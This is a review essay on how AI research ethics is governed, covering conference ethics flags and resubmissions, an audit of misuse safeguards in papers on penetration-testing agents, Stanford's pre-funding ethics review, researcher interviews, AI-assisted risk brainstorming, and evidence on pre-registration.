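The NeurIPS ethics review in 2022 was no better than the previous year's. In *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) report that 103 of the 419 flagged main-track papers had no apparent ethical issue, and that reviewers had flagged more than 112 without giving a reason. The organisers also had to search submissions for terms such as "surveillance" and "facial recognition" to find problematic papers that reviewers had missed.

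Trends in the number of ethics flags are hard to interpret. The share of flagged submissions fell from 4.37% in 2022 to 3.77% in 2023, and NeurIPS (2023) took this and similar figures as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. But the conference had also started requiring main-track reviewers to name a specific area of concern, which probably discouraged careless flags. The share would also have fallen if reviewers had been less attentive.

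### What authors did after rejection

The best evidence on whether flags change research comes from *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026), which followed flagged papers after they left the conference. The study used ICLR because it publishes all submissions and their reviews, while NeurIPS publishes a rejected paper only if its authors agree.

Nishi and colleagues collected 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 with an ethics flag. Of these, 1,857 had been rejected by ICLR or withdrawn by their authors. The researchers then searched a large index of academic papers for later versions of these submissions. Authors often change the title, abstract or list of co-authors, so a program could only suggest candidates. The team read the 601 best matches and confirmed 446 as resubmissions.

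For each pair, they located the ethical concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. A new paragraph about limitations or harms counted as a change of wording. A revision counted as a change to the research only if it affected procedures (such as consent, oversight or release) or methods (such as data, models or evaluations).

| Change related to the flagged concern | Resubmissions | Share |
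|---|---|---|
| None observable | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly wording | 153 | 34.3% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1.1% |

Of the resubmissions, 76 (17%) showed a change to the research. Some teams had added safety evaluations, obtained consent or approval from a review board, or removed information that identified people. Others had changed how they released the data or who could get it, which is the kind of change most likely to affect misuse. However, Nishi and colleagues don't give separate figures for flags about misuse, so the 17% also covers concerns about fairness, consent and research practice.

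To find out why authors did or did not make changes, Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often answered ethical criticism at length and conceded part of it while reviewers could still raise their scores. After a rejection, authors left some of these concessions out of the next version. The original reviewers no longer had any influence, and the next conference's reviewers might never hear of the problem. The researchers do not say how many concessions were dropped, so their findings show that this happens but not how often.

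In most of the 25 cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. In at least one of these, that reviewer gave the paper a 6, while the others gave it a 4 or 5. An author who wants such a paper accepted next time has good reason to address the technical complaints first.

Nishi and colleagues also requested interviews about the 25 papers, and three authors agreed. The first described the resubmissions as "mostly similar", with more tables and metrics, and thought that peer reviews were "mostly to filter out papers". The second accepted several criticisms as fair but called peer review "really about an editorial process". This author's team had cut the part that reviewers disliked, rewritten the introduction for computer scientists, and recruited 5,000 participants for another round of annotation. The research therefore did change, but it is unclear from the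 interview whether the flag was the reason. The third had rewritten the introduction and abstract, left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared review to a "coin flip".

Three people out of 25 can't represent AI researchers in general, and those with a grievance may have been more willing to talk. But the third author's comparison is roughly right for ethics flags, given how rarely the two NeurIPS committees agreed.

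### Whether 17% is too high or too low

The 17% figure may overstate the effect of flags because it counts changes made after a flag, whatever their cause, and there was no comparison group of papers without flags. Authors often add experiments or restrict a dataset between submissions for their own reasons or because a technical reviewer asked, and some of the 76 teams would have done the same without a flag.

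A comparison group should be fairly easy to construct. Flagging depends so much on who reviews a paper that there must be many unflagged papers on the same topics with the same problems. Researchers could trace those papers to their resubmissions and count how many were changed in similar ways. The difference between the two groups would be a much better estimate of the effect of flagging.

Other gaps in the design could make the figure too low. The most important, which Nishi and colleagues acknowledge, is that some teams may have abandoned their projects because of the flag. The study found no confirmed resubmission for 1,411 of the 1,857 papers. Most of these teams probably gave up for other reasons, published under an unrecognisable title or had not yet resubmitted. But if the flag caused teams to abandon even one in ten of the 1,411 projects, that would add about 140 to the 76 with observed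 changes. Abandonment might also be the right response to the most dangerous projects.

The study also excludes the roughly 640 flagged papers that ICLR accepted. ICLR has the most power over these because it can refuse to publish them until the authors make a change. It has no power over rejected papers, so the study measures the effect of flags where one would expect it to be weakest.

Many flags were probably unfounded. Suppose that 35% of the 446 had no merit, the same share as the papers at NeurIPS in 2021 for which two ethics reviewers agreed on this, and that none of those led to changes in the research. The 76 changes would then be 26% of the remaining 290 valid concerns. Even on this generous assumption, about three quarters of authors with a real problem did not change their methods or procedures.

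The reviewer may also have wanted only new wording, as in many of the NeurIPS ethics reviews that Liu and colleagues read. When an author adds the requested paragraph, Nishi and colleagues still count the case as one without a change to the research. That is the right way to count if the question is whether research becomes safer, but it is less fair as a judgement of authors who did what the reviewer asked.

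Many of the rejected papers may never have had an ethics review. In 2023 ICLR gave priority to higher-scoring papers, so researchers who submitted a low-scoring paper may have seen only a ticked box and a few sentences from an ordinary reviewer. If other years were similar, the study mostly tests the effect of flags, and a detailed review by an expert might work better.

The last year in the sample was also unusual. It supplied 1,100 of the 2,498 flags, and authors had only a few months to resubmit before the study appeared. According to ICLR (2026), someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing software to reveal the identities of authors and reviewers. The organisers reset all scores to what they had been before the authors replied and froze the discussion, so authors and reviewers could not negotiate changes as they normally do.

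Despite these reservations, the study suggests that ethics flags on papers the conference then rejects seldom lead to visible changes in the research, and that about half the time they don't lead to new wording either.

### Papers on offensive-security agents

An ethics flag can concern anything from underpaid annotators to weapons. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that present AI agents for penetration testing, a field where misuse is the main worry. In penetration testing, security experts attack a computer system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Someone who obtains such an agent could also use it to attack a system without the owner's permission.

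The researchers scored each paper on eleven points they derived from a well-known set of ethical principles for computing research and from the rules of security conferences. The first author coded the papers, and two language models then coded them again so that the researchers could review any disagreements.

Of the papers, 57% acknowledged that the work was dual use, and 15% reported a concrete countermeasure against misuse, such as restricted access or specific advice to defenders. But 91% described precautions that protected the experiment itself, such as running the agent in an isolated environment or having a person approve its actions. The researchers were clearly able to think about safety and take practical steps, but they mostly did so to prevent accidents in their own laboratory that would have harmed them or interrupted the work.

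If general advice on security also counts as a countermeasure, the share rises from 15% to 33%. Authors who acknowledged dual use were significantly more likely to offer at least general advice (52%, against 9% of the others). They also offered concrete countermeasures more often (23% against 4%), but that difference could be due to chance in a sample this small.

Half of the papers came with public code or instructions for the agent. Their authors acknowledged dual use more often than those who released neither (70% against 44%). People who are about to release something risky may think harder about the danger, or a warning may make release seem acceptable, which would be a form of responsibility shifting. The audit doesn't establish which explanation is right, but it shows that authors often warn about misuse and release the tool anyway.

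Happe and Cito's study comes closer than any other study of research papers to measuring action against misuse. The tools have an obvious harmful use, and Happe and Cito looked for specific measures against it, not just mentions of risk. Still, they could only record what authors wrote. In 43% of the papers, authors did not say whether the tool was available, and some may have withheld it for safety without saying so. Happe and Cito therefore treat a missing item only as a gap in reporting. They also did not investigate whether anyone had misused the agents, so they could not tell whether releases that looked unsafe did harm or whether countermeasures prevented any.

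Ordinary peer review does not seem to have made much difference to how often papers discussed ethics. The 19 papers found only through a search that included preprints, which are posted online without peer review, discussed ethics about one and a half times as often as the 35 from an index of published work, though the difference was not statistically significant.

### The 2026 rules at security conferences

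Security conferences now have firmer rules than AI conferences. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 requirements of six of them: USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), its European counterpart (EuroS&P), CCS, NDSS and AsiaCCS. All six reserve the right to reject a paper that does not comply.

| Requirement | Compulsory | Conditional or encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ethics section | USENIX Security, IEEE S&P | CCS, NDSS |
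| Analysis of benefits and harms | USENIX Security, EuroS&P, NDSS | IEEE S&P, CCS |
| Measures to reduce harm | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P, CCS, NDSS |
| Discussion of dual use or misuse | None | USENIX Security, CCS |

USENIX, which runs USENIX Security, has the strictest rules. Authors must add an appendix called "Ethical Considerations" in which they analyse how the research affects each group with a stake in it, or justify another approach. They must also attest that they believe both the research and their plans for after publication are ethical. The chairs may reject a paper without review if the appendix is missing, inadequate or misnamed.

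Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues report in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* that when USENIX Security made an ethics section compulsory for 2025, it rejected over 20% of papers in the first cycle, mostly because the section was missing. Some of the 20 security researchers they interviewed warned that too much regulation would encourage researchers merely to comply, for instance by having a language model write the section.

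No conference in the table unconditionally requires authors to discuss misuse, and only USENIX Security unconditionally requires measures to reduce harm. Even USENIX Security lets authors who offer no remedy list the remaining risks instead. Happe and Cito therefore doubt that the rules will get researchers to act on the dangers they acknowledge.

Another USENIX rule could increase the danger. Authors must share the code and data needed to evaluate a paper when they submit it, and the conference accepts the paper only if everything shared at submission stays public. They may withhold something to prevent attackers from using it before defences are in place, but they have to explain why, so releasing everything is easier, much as it is under the NeurIPS checklist.

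Most of the 54 papers predate the 2026 rules, so Happe and Cito suggest using them as a baseline. A later audit could show whether more authors report countermeasures. To be convincing, it would need papers from the same kinds of venue in both periods, and a comparison with preprints or with conferences that did not change their rules. Otherwise, a general rise in concern about AI attacks could look like an effect of the rules. The audit would also need more papers. By a rough calculation, 54 papers from each period would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in reporting from 15% to about 39%, while the same chance of detecting a rise to 30% would take about 120 from each.

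Better reporting by authors would not show whether they acted differently. The auditors could check this by trying to download the tools that are supposed to be restricted. They should also look for papers that moved elsewhere. If researchers avoid the strict conferences and post their riskiest work as preprints instead, the conferences' record will improve while the same tools remain available. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues, 2024) points out that preprint archives provide less oversight than conferences do. To find out whether ethics review reduces misuse, researchers would have to trace the tools that attackers use back to published work, which nobody has done systematically.

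### Proposed remedies

Nishi and colleagues recommend three changes, the easiest of which is to match reviewers to papers better. At NeurIPS in 2021, 92 of the 105 ethics reviewers had expertise in discrimination and fairness, an area in which 34 papers were flagged. Only 13 had expertise in legal compliance, for which 28 papers were flagged. Authors are more likely to accept criticism from a reviewer who knows their subject and has understood the paper.

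Even a well-matched reviewer sees the paper only after the research is finished, and has no influence after a rejection. Improving the flags themselves would probably help more. According to ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, anyone who flags a paper must justify the flag in writing, and the ethics chairs make an initial assessment before they assign a full review. This takes little effort and should eliminate many of the groundless flags that waste ethics reviewers' time and lead authors to ignore flags altogether.

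The second proposal is to review projects earlier. Authors would have to submit a short ethics plan while they could still change the data collection and experiments, and only those who did could later submit the full paper. This would address the most basic weakness of conference review. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) describes an even earlier process, which starts before researchers receive funding.

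Early review would be difficult at the scale of a large conference. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions in 2026. Giving each one a single early review would have taken about 3,900 reviewers, even if each had reviewed five, the most that NeurIPS asks of its ethics reviewers. The NeurIPS call for ethics reviewers in 2023 attracted 396. Many projects also have no target conference at the planning stage, or change direction afterward. A conference could more realistically require early review only for a few kinds of work that could obviously be misused, such as attack agents or face generation.

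The third proposal, which Nishi and colleagues stress most, is to carry flags over to the next venue. Authors who resubmit a paper would confidentially disclose the type of concern and whether they had changed the research or disputed the criticism. An independent ethics reviewer would assess the matter, while the ordinary reviewers would learn nothing about the earlier review. This is compatible with the current NeurIPS rule that reviewers should not actively seek out previous reviews of a resubmission.

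Carrying flags over would keep the responsibility with the authors, who can now shed it by submitting the paper elsewhere. It would also make it harder for them to drop a concession. But if every flag were carried over, many authors would have to answer repeatedly for a concern that was never justified. Carrying over only flags that an ethics reviewer had confirmed would be fairer and less work. Conferences would then have to give flagged papers an ethics review even when they intended to reject them, as NeurIPS did in 2021.

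The proposal also relies on authors to disclose their own flags, and the incentive to do so is weakest for authors with the most to hide. A new venue could check the public reviews of ICLR papers, but it would need the NeurIPS organisers' help to check most papers that NeurIPS rejected. NeurIPS may already tell its sister conferences who has violated its code of ethics, which offers some precedent for sharing this information. Even a shared record would not stop authors from posting the paper and its code online.

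## What researchers say, and trials of risk assessment at the start of a project

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review (ESR), which reviews AI projects before they begin, started in 2020 with a grant programme run by the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe the first year in *ESR*. They attached the review to grants because a university has few other ways to make AI researchers take part. Most AI projects at Stanford go ahead without review by an institutional review board, and under US rules these boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying research results.

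### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

The review has six steps:

1. Researchers submit a statement with their grant application, usually of about a page. They describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explain how the design of the project will reduce them.
2. The funder judges the applications on merit as usual, and forwards those it would like to fund.
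3. At least two members of a faculty panel read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and score their level of concern from 1 to 5.
4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decides which teams have to reply.
5. Those teams discuss the problems with the panel's chairs and revise their plans, more than once if necessary.
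6. The panel sends the funder its recommendation. The funder makes the final decision and releases the money only when the review is complete.

In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the 35 for small "seed" grants, 39% in total. It eventually supported all 41, although at least one member had wanted to veto several. The first year therefore doesn't show whether the panel would block a grant.

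For 26 of the 35 small projects, the panel raised at least one risk that the applicants had not mentioned. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, a study of European grant proposals, similarly remarks that researchers are generally poor at identifying ethical issues in their own work. But the panel offered specific remedies on only six projects, so, like a checklist, it mostly helped researchers recognise risks and left them to work out how to respond.

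In a survey after the review, 58% of respondents said it had influenced the design of their project. The later journal version, *Ethics and society review*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. These figures correspond to 15 of 26 people. "Influenced" is vague, so the follow-up interviews with 16 researchers are more informative. Four named a concrete change. One team working on well-being in buildings was considering making privacy its main research question, and another researcher had changed how the project dealt with privacy and dual use. Six others said it was too early to name a change but expected an effect. Five reported no change, and one had already collected the data that the panel was worried about.

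The share falls from 58% to 25% when someone asks what exactly changed. Some of the six undecided researchers may have made changes later, but nobody has reported whether they did.

The panel handled the risk of misuse in different ways. Applicants proposing AI models for satellite images acknowledged that authoritarian states could use them for surveillance. They argued that such states already had better data, and promised to work only on sustainability. The panel objected that naming a malicious use does nothing to stop it, but let the project through without requiring a reply. It sent back a project on sensing stress at work because employers or governments could use the sensors to monitor people. It eventually accepted a promise to explain the privacy protections, and why they matter, in every resulting paper, which is mainly a commitment to better reporting. A team building AI tutors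 made a firmer commitment to design the system for classrooms with a teacher present, but this was meant to protect teachers' jobs, not to prevent misuse.

The evaluation of the Stanford review has large gaps, most of which Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge. It covered one university and had no comparison group. Nobody measured the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few had applied to the programme because it included an ethics review. The published results don't include a check on whether teams kept their promises, though the organisers planned to ask for annual updates.

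Even so, the review has an advantage over conference review, because it reaches researchers while they can still change the project and still need the funding that depends on it. One engineer said the team spent two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology so that it would not be embarrassed in front of the panel. But the reviewers' leverage is limited, since researchers can look for money elsewhere. Bernstein and colleagues mention this as a protection for academic freedom, but it also lets a determined team avoid the review.

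The programme has since grown. Stanford HAI's *Response NSF RFI Research Ethics* (2024), a letter to the US National Science Foundation, reports over 160 reviewed proposals, more than 250 researchers and $67 million in research funds. Misuse came up as a risk in 61% of HAI projects. In the first year, applicants raised dual use in ten of the 35 small projects and the panel added it in eight more, about half in total.

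The letter's best example concerns an algorithm for predicting whether new chemicals are toxic. Examples in the form helped the applicants realise that someone could use it to develop poisons. They promised to publicise the intended uses and monitor how people used the tool. The panel wanted more, so the team consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and came back for help. The ESR then developed a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine. This is a good result for an early review, but it is a single case chosen by the people who run the programme. Stanford HAI gives no new figures on how many projects changed.

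It is unclear how many proposals such a review can handle. Members of the ESR team write in *Looking Beyond the IRB* (Waeiss, Levi and colleagues, 2025) that reviewing hundreds or thousands of proposals takes a great deal of unpaid work by colleagues, and that a larger process could turn into a perfunctory checklist. They add that the European Research Council makes researchers' promises part of the grant contract when a project raises complex ethical issues. Stanford could do the same, which would make the promises easier for the funder to enforce.

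*The Case for Anticipating Undesirable Consequences of Computing Innovations* (2023) describes a voluntary approach at the University of Washington, whose computer science school encourages researchers to write reports on the possible consequences of their work, which they can attach to papers or grant applications. At that time the organisers had not studied how many researchers would do so. Voluntary reports lose less goodwill than a compulsory review, but mostly people who already care about the subject will write them.

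### Why academics seldom act on their concerns

Surveys and interviews help explain why a compulsory review might be necessary. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, asked 50 people about the impact statement that NeurIPS required that year. Most of the 37 who had submitted a paper spent less than two hours on the statement, and 31 of them wrote it without help from outside the team. Over three quarters believed the statement had played no part in the decision on their paper, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge it.

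Of the respondents, 56% said "broader impact" was the wrong way to frame the requirement. Some valued being made to think about the subject. Others felt unqualified or called the requirement a burden, and one wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Examples would have helped, according to 92%.

Two hours was also enough for the Stanford engineer's team to think of several bad uses, so the time spent is not alarming in itself. But that team did this before starting the project and expected a panel to read the result.

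Do, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *That's important, but...*, interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American research universities, who all did applied work that could lead to systems for the public. They asked about unintended consequences in general, including bias and offensive output as well as misuse. All 20 thought it important to consider such consequences, and 18 had worked on something that turned out to have some. Yet Do and colleagues concluded that none considered them proactively. Ten said they did not spend enough time on the question, and four said they spent none.

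The most common explanations were that nobody had taught them a method and that academic careers reward fast publication. Several researchers also had reasons for thinking the duty was not theirs:

- Some wrongly expected their institutional review board to catch such problems.
- Some thought that research with good intentions was unlikely to do harm.
- Some believed their work was too obscure to misuse. A language researcher argued that anyone who wanted to mass-produce fake news would choose a different model.
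- Some felt they had no control over what others did. One had worked on a computer vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people, and accepted this because it was partly why the project had funding.

One doctoral student recalled that an adviser had turned down a research idea because people could use it for harm, so the claim that nobody was proactive is slightly too strong. This was early risk assessment, although it happened in a conversation and not through a procedure. Three of the 20 interviewees had dropped a project or an idea because of its consequences. Interviews are valuable for finding such cases, even with a small sample.

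The view that misuse is somebody else's problem also appears in a survey of researchers who work on text generation. The board of the Association for Computational Linguistics had asked its special interest groups for an overview of dual-use issues, and *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (van Miltenburg, 2025) reports one group's answers. The survey went to a mailing list of 400 to 500 people, and 23 responded. They named disinformation, impersonation, manipulative persuasion and fraud. They also named lost jobs and energy use, because the survey defined dual use as any unintended harm.

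Two respondents saw little point in the question. One called it "ridiculous" and compared language technology to a hammer or a kitchen sink, whose harmful effects depend only on the user's imagination. The comparison is partly right, since a researcher can't prevent every misuse of a general tool. Unlike a hammer, though, language technology can let one person write a million personalised fraudulent emails, and its developers can add a filter.

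Many of the remedies respondents proposed would require action from other people, such as governments, website registries or users who need better education. Others were for researchers to carry out, including watermarks that identify generated text and safeguards that make a model refuse certain tasks. One suggestion was to release as much as possible openly so that others can examine it, though this could make misuse easier. The survey did not cover whether respondents had applied any of these remedies in their own work.

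### Ethics work inside companies

Research in companies can reach the public faster than academic research. In the summer of 2023, Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan interviewed 25 researchers with experience at 12 technology companies for *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024). All but two initially confused harm to society with ordinary research ethics, such as protecting study participants. Sixteen said they began to think about a paper's impact statement only shortly before the deadline.

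Many of these researchers believed that their work affected society only through their company's products. They often didn't know whether a product team would use their work, and had little say in how. Several concluded that product teams should be responsible for preventing harm, and one said it would be "unfair" to expect researchers to do it. Shifting responsibility this way could be legitimate, because the product team knows what it is building and can still change it. However, at least nine of the 25 said colleagues in other teams, including product teams, had overlooked researchers' advice about possible harm. One research group had written guidelines on facial recognition, but another team put the technology into an internal tool without following them. If these accounts are accurate, the people who were given responsibility did no more to prevent harm than before.

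A computational biologist could think of only one serious harm from the work, that someone might use it to build biological weapons, and saw no need to worry about this because the government would notice. On reflection, the biologist agreed that accidental misuse was still worth assessing.

Researchers who recognise a danger may still keep quiet, and a better assessment form would not solve that problem. A junior researcher working on face-swapping software had thought about how people under 18 might misuse it, but did not want to spoil a manager's enthusiasm. Another said that layoffs of AI ethics researchers had discouraged colleagues from telling managers about possible harm.

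Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at technology companies. Many had set up standard procedures, such as documentation, reusable tools and checks before a product's release. But the procedures were often separate from product decisions, so a company could follow them without changing what it built. The ethics staff had no authority over products and depended on support from senior management. They also found it hard to convince product teams of harms that had not yet happened, particularly when those teams had deadlines.

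Ethics teams got further when they could present a problem as a matter of legal compliance or product quality. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", because other ethical concerns tend to drop out. This is a particular problem for preventing misuse. Someone can use a face-swapping app for blackmail even if the app has no quality defect. Unless a law applies, the ethics team has to argue from a speculative harm to someone who isn't a customer.

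Both studies drew on interviews with researchers and ethics staff, not with product teams, who might have said that the advice came late or was too vague to use. Researchers in the study by Deng and colleagues partly confirm this. One described a product team that had already integrated a model by the time the paper on its limitations came out.

The interviews suggest that a company checklist needs three things to work. First, management has to care about the answers. One researcher thought the way to influence product teams was through compliance programmes or the teams' performance targets. Second, the checklist has to fit into the work. Researchers wanted concrete examples and the freedom to answer questions in any order and return to them as the project developed. Some also wished they had met the company's legal or compliance staff earlier. Third, people who raise concerns need protection,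 because otherwise the most junior ones will say nothing. The Stanford review gives its panel members similar protection by having them write their first comments anonymously, to avoid damaging relations with colleagues.

### Brainstorming risks with an AI

Researchers at Stanford, at NeurIPS and in companies asked for more help thinking of possible harms. A language model could provide some of it cheaply. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) tested this with 54 people in ten workshops. Teams imagined they were developing either a chatbot companion or a system for allocating donor kidneys, and listed its benefits, its risks and ways to reduce the risks. Some teams could call on an assistant that used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model now well behind the best.

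| Ideas recorded | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidneys, with AI | Kidneys, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Ways to reduce risks | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| Total | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |

Teams with the assistant had 48% more ideas about the chatbot and 41% more about the kidney system. (Govers and colleagues give 22% for the kidney system, which doesn't match their own counts.) But half of the extra ideas about the chatbot were benefits, which researchers rarely need help to think of. Teams with the assistant listed 20% more risks for the chatbot and 10% more for the kidney system. The assistant was more useful for finding remedies, and teams that used it on the kidney system listed twice as many as teams without it.

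People with legal or AI engineering jobs rated the ideas. For the chatbot, they found the risks and remedies from AI-assisted teams more plausible and the remedies more likely to work (3.67 against 3.40 on a five-point scale). For the kidney system, the ratings hardly differed, though the AI-assisted teams' remedies again scored slightly higher. Ideas from AI-assisted teams were about as original as the others. The risks people came up with themselves tended to concern society and the long term, while those from the assistant mostly concerned what the model could do.

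These differences are less certain than they look because the ten workshops had only one team for each combination of method, system and assistance, with three brainstorming methods for the chatbot and two for the kidney system. One talkative or knowledgeable team could therefore account for much of a difference. The statistical tests also compared ratings of individual ideas, although ideas from the same team are not independent.

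Using the assistant also made participants less anxious about the chatbot, more confident that they could assess risks and more comfortable recommending the chatbot to a friend or relative. Govers and colleagues count this as an improvement. It could equally be a problem, because a risk assessment that makes people more comfortable with a product may also make them less inclined to change it. The workshops couldn't test this, because the participants had no real product to change.

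Participants wanted to do the thinking themselves, coming up with their own ideas first and calling on the AI assistant when they were stuck. They disliked an earlier version that made suggestions unprompted, and some worried that the assistant's ideas would steer them away from better ones. They were happy to let it sort ideas into groups and look up real incidents, and several wanted it to take notes. Fewer than a quarter of the final ideas came directly from the AI. One participant admitted that the team became less critical of the assistant when time was short. Many researchers also write their impact statements when they are short of time.

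### What self-report can establish

Interviews and surveys are the best way to learn why researchers ignore a risk or keep quiet about it, since papers don't include those reasons. They can also show that something happens, such as a team abandoning an idea because of possible misuse, but they are much worse at showing how often it happens.

People choose whether to answer these surveys, so those who respond may not represent the whole group. The survey of text-generation researchers got 23 responses from a list of at least 400 people, so we can't tell from it what share of the field worries about fraud. Abuhamad and Rheault recruited people through mailing lists, chat groups and social media, and got 37 submitters in a year when NeurIPS received more than 9,000 papers. People with strong opinions for or against the requirement were probably more likely to respond. The Stanford survey had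 a higher response rate, with answers from 23 of 35 projects. But if 58% of those 23 projects changed, the true share for all 35 could be from 38% to 72%, depending on the 12 that didn't answer.

The other main problem is social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. Researchers who have just received a grant after an ethics review have a reason to say that the review was worthwhile. Do and colleagues tried to reduce this pressure by telling participants that the topic was fairly new to computer science and by asking about habits in their labs as well as their own. When 14 of 20 computer scientists admit to spending too little time or none on the consequences of their work, the admission is more believable because it is unflattering. The 58% at Stanford is a flattering answer and deserves more suspicion, as do company researchers' accounts of good advice that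 others ignored.

Stanford has records of the risks and promised remedies for more than 160 proposals. A better test would compare these with the papers, code and models that the projects produced, much as Nishi and colleagues compared flagged papers with their resubmissions. To separate the effect of the review from what careful researchers would have done anyway, a funder could randomly assign half of its successful applicants to a review before they receive the money and the other half to a review a year later. Comparing the two groups' safeguards just before the delayed reviews would show whether the early reviews had made a difference.

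## Whether pre-registration makes findings more reliable

Pre-registration, unlike ethics review, is mainly meant to keep researchers from misleading themselves and their readers about what they found. It spread through psychology and economics after many published results turned out to be unreliable. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration repeated a large number of published studies. Vaccaro (2026) recounts in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repetitions did, and the effects in the repetitions were about half as large.

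### Why more analyses mean more false positives

By convention, researchers call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than 5% of the time. Somebody who runs a single test for an effect that doesn't exist therefore has a 5% chance of a false positive and a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. With k independent analyses, the chance that all of them find nothing is 0.95^k, so the chance of at least one false positive is:

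1 − 0.95^k

| Independent analyses (k) | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 11 | 43% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |

Researchers can easily get to eleven, since two rules for excluding outliers, three outcome measures and two statistical tests already make twelve combinations. These wouldn't be independent because they would all use the same data, so the real risk would usually be lower than the formula gives. But it would still be above 5%, and a reader who sees only the combination that worked can't tell that others were tried.

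*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) gives the example of Brian Wansink's food laboratory at Cornell University, which was known for reporting, for example, that larger plates make people overeat. Investigators found that the laboratory had often sliced and reanalysed its data until it found a significant result. Journals retracted 18 of its papers. P-hacking can also be unintentional. A researcher who runs only one analysis, but chooses it after looking at the data, has a similar problem, because different data would have led to a different choice.

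A pre-analysis plan removes the choice. If the researcher names one analysis in advance, k is 1 and the risk is back to 5%. A plan can also name all eleven and require each to pass a stricter threshold of about 0.45%, which keeps the total risk near 5%. The researcher may still try other analyses, but readers can see that these were not in the plan and treat them as exploratory, meaning they suggest hypotheses rather than test them.

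A public plan may also reduce publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results and of authors to leave the rest unpublished, because readers can look for planned results that never appeared. But the plan doesn't force anyone to publish those results. Suppose 20 teams test the same non-existent effect, each with a flawless plan. The chance that at least one gets a false positive is again 64%. If only one such team publishes, readers see a properly registered study with a wrong result and may never hear of the other 19.

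Registered reports are meant to solve this. As Chambers and Tzavella explain in *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports* (2021), journals choose them by their question, theory and methods. Journals would then publish all 20 papers, and readers could see that the one positive result was probably due to chance. However, a journal can't publish a study that its authors abandon halfway.

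### Evidence from other fields

P-hacking tends to produce a surplus of published results that only just pass the significance threshold. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) examined the pattern of 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. They found no evidence that registration in itself reduced p-hacking or publication bias. Where researchers had also filed a pre-analysis plan, the pattern was consistent with less of both.

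Brodeur and colleagues attribute this to the many registrations that lack a plan or have too little detail to constrain researchers. An economist who registers a study of "the effect of training on earnings" can still decide later whose earnings to count and over what period.

Results from sports science are less encouraging. In *The Uptake of Preregistration*, Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026) examined 2,006 articles published in 19 journals in 2024. The studies in 201 of these articles were registered, and 134 of those articles contained a hypothesis.

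| Did the results support the hypothesis? | Registered (134) | Not registered (1,072) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 45.5% | 56.7% |
| Partly | 26.1% | 28.3% |
| No | 28.4% | 14.8% |

The difference in full support was statistically significant, but Bennett and colleagues call it negligible because Cramér's V, a standard measure of effect size, was only 0.07. That slightly understates the difference. V depends partly on group sizes, and with equal numbers of registered and unregistered studies the same percentages would give about 0.11, which counts as weak. When the team planned its sample, it treated a difference of about ten percentage points as practically meaningful, and it found eleven. Registered studies were also nearly twice as likely to report that a hypothesis had failed outright.

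More worryingly, the hypothesis in 93 of the 134 articles (69%) did not match the registration. The registration contained no hypothesis in 80 cases and a different one in 13. Some researchers may have added a hypothesis only because the journal expected one. But 12 articles without a hypothesis had one in the registration, and in seven of these the results had not supported it, which looks more like researchers leaving out predictions that failed.

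Psychology has similar problems. Bennett and colleagues cite an analysis of 459 registered psychology studies, of which 52% left out registered hypotheses and 57% added new ones. In another study they cite, which covered 201 registered articles with public reviews, only 18% of reviewers or editors mentioned the registration and 10% discussed how it compared with the manuscript. That leaves the checking to readers, who have less time for it and cannot make the authors correct anything. Checklists for animal research had the same weakness, since authors could enter page numbers that nobody looked up.

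In research that links brain measurements to personality, intelligence or mental illness, registration is even rarer. Wacker, Paul and Scharfenecker (2026), in *Brain Association Studies in 2024*, found that 26 of 515 studies were registered. Of the registered studies, 81% reported at least one significant association, compared with 97% of the others. But only 12 of the 26 (46%) reported an association predicted in the registration. Without the registrations, readers could not have told the predicted associations from the unplanned ones.

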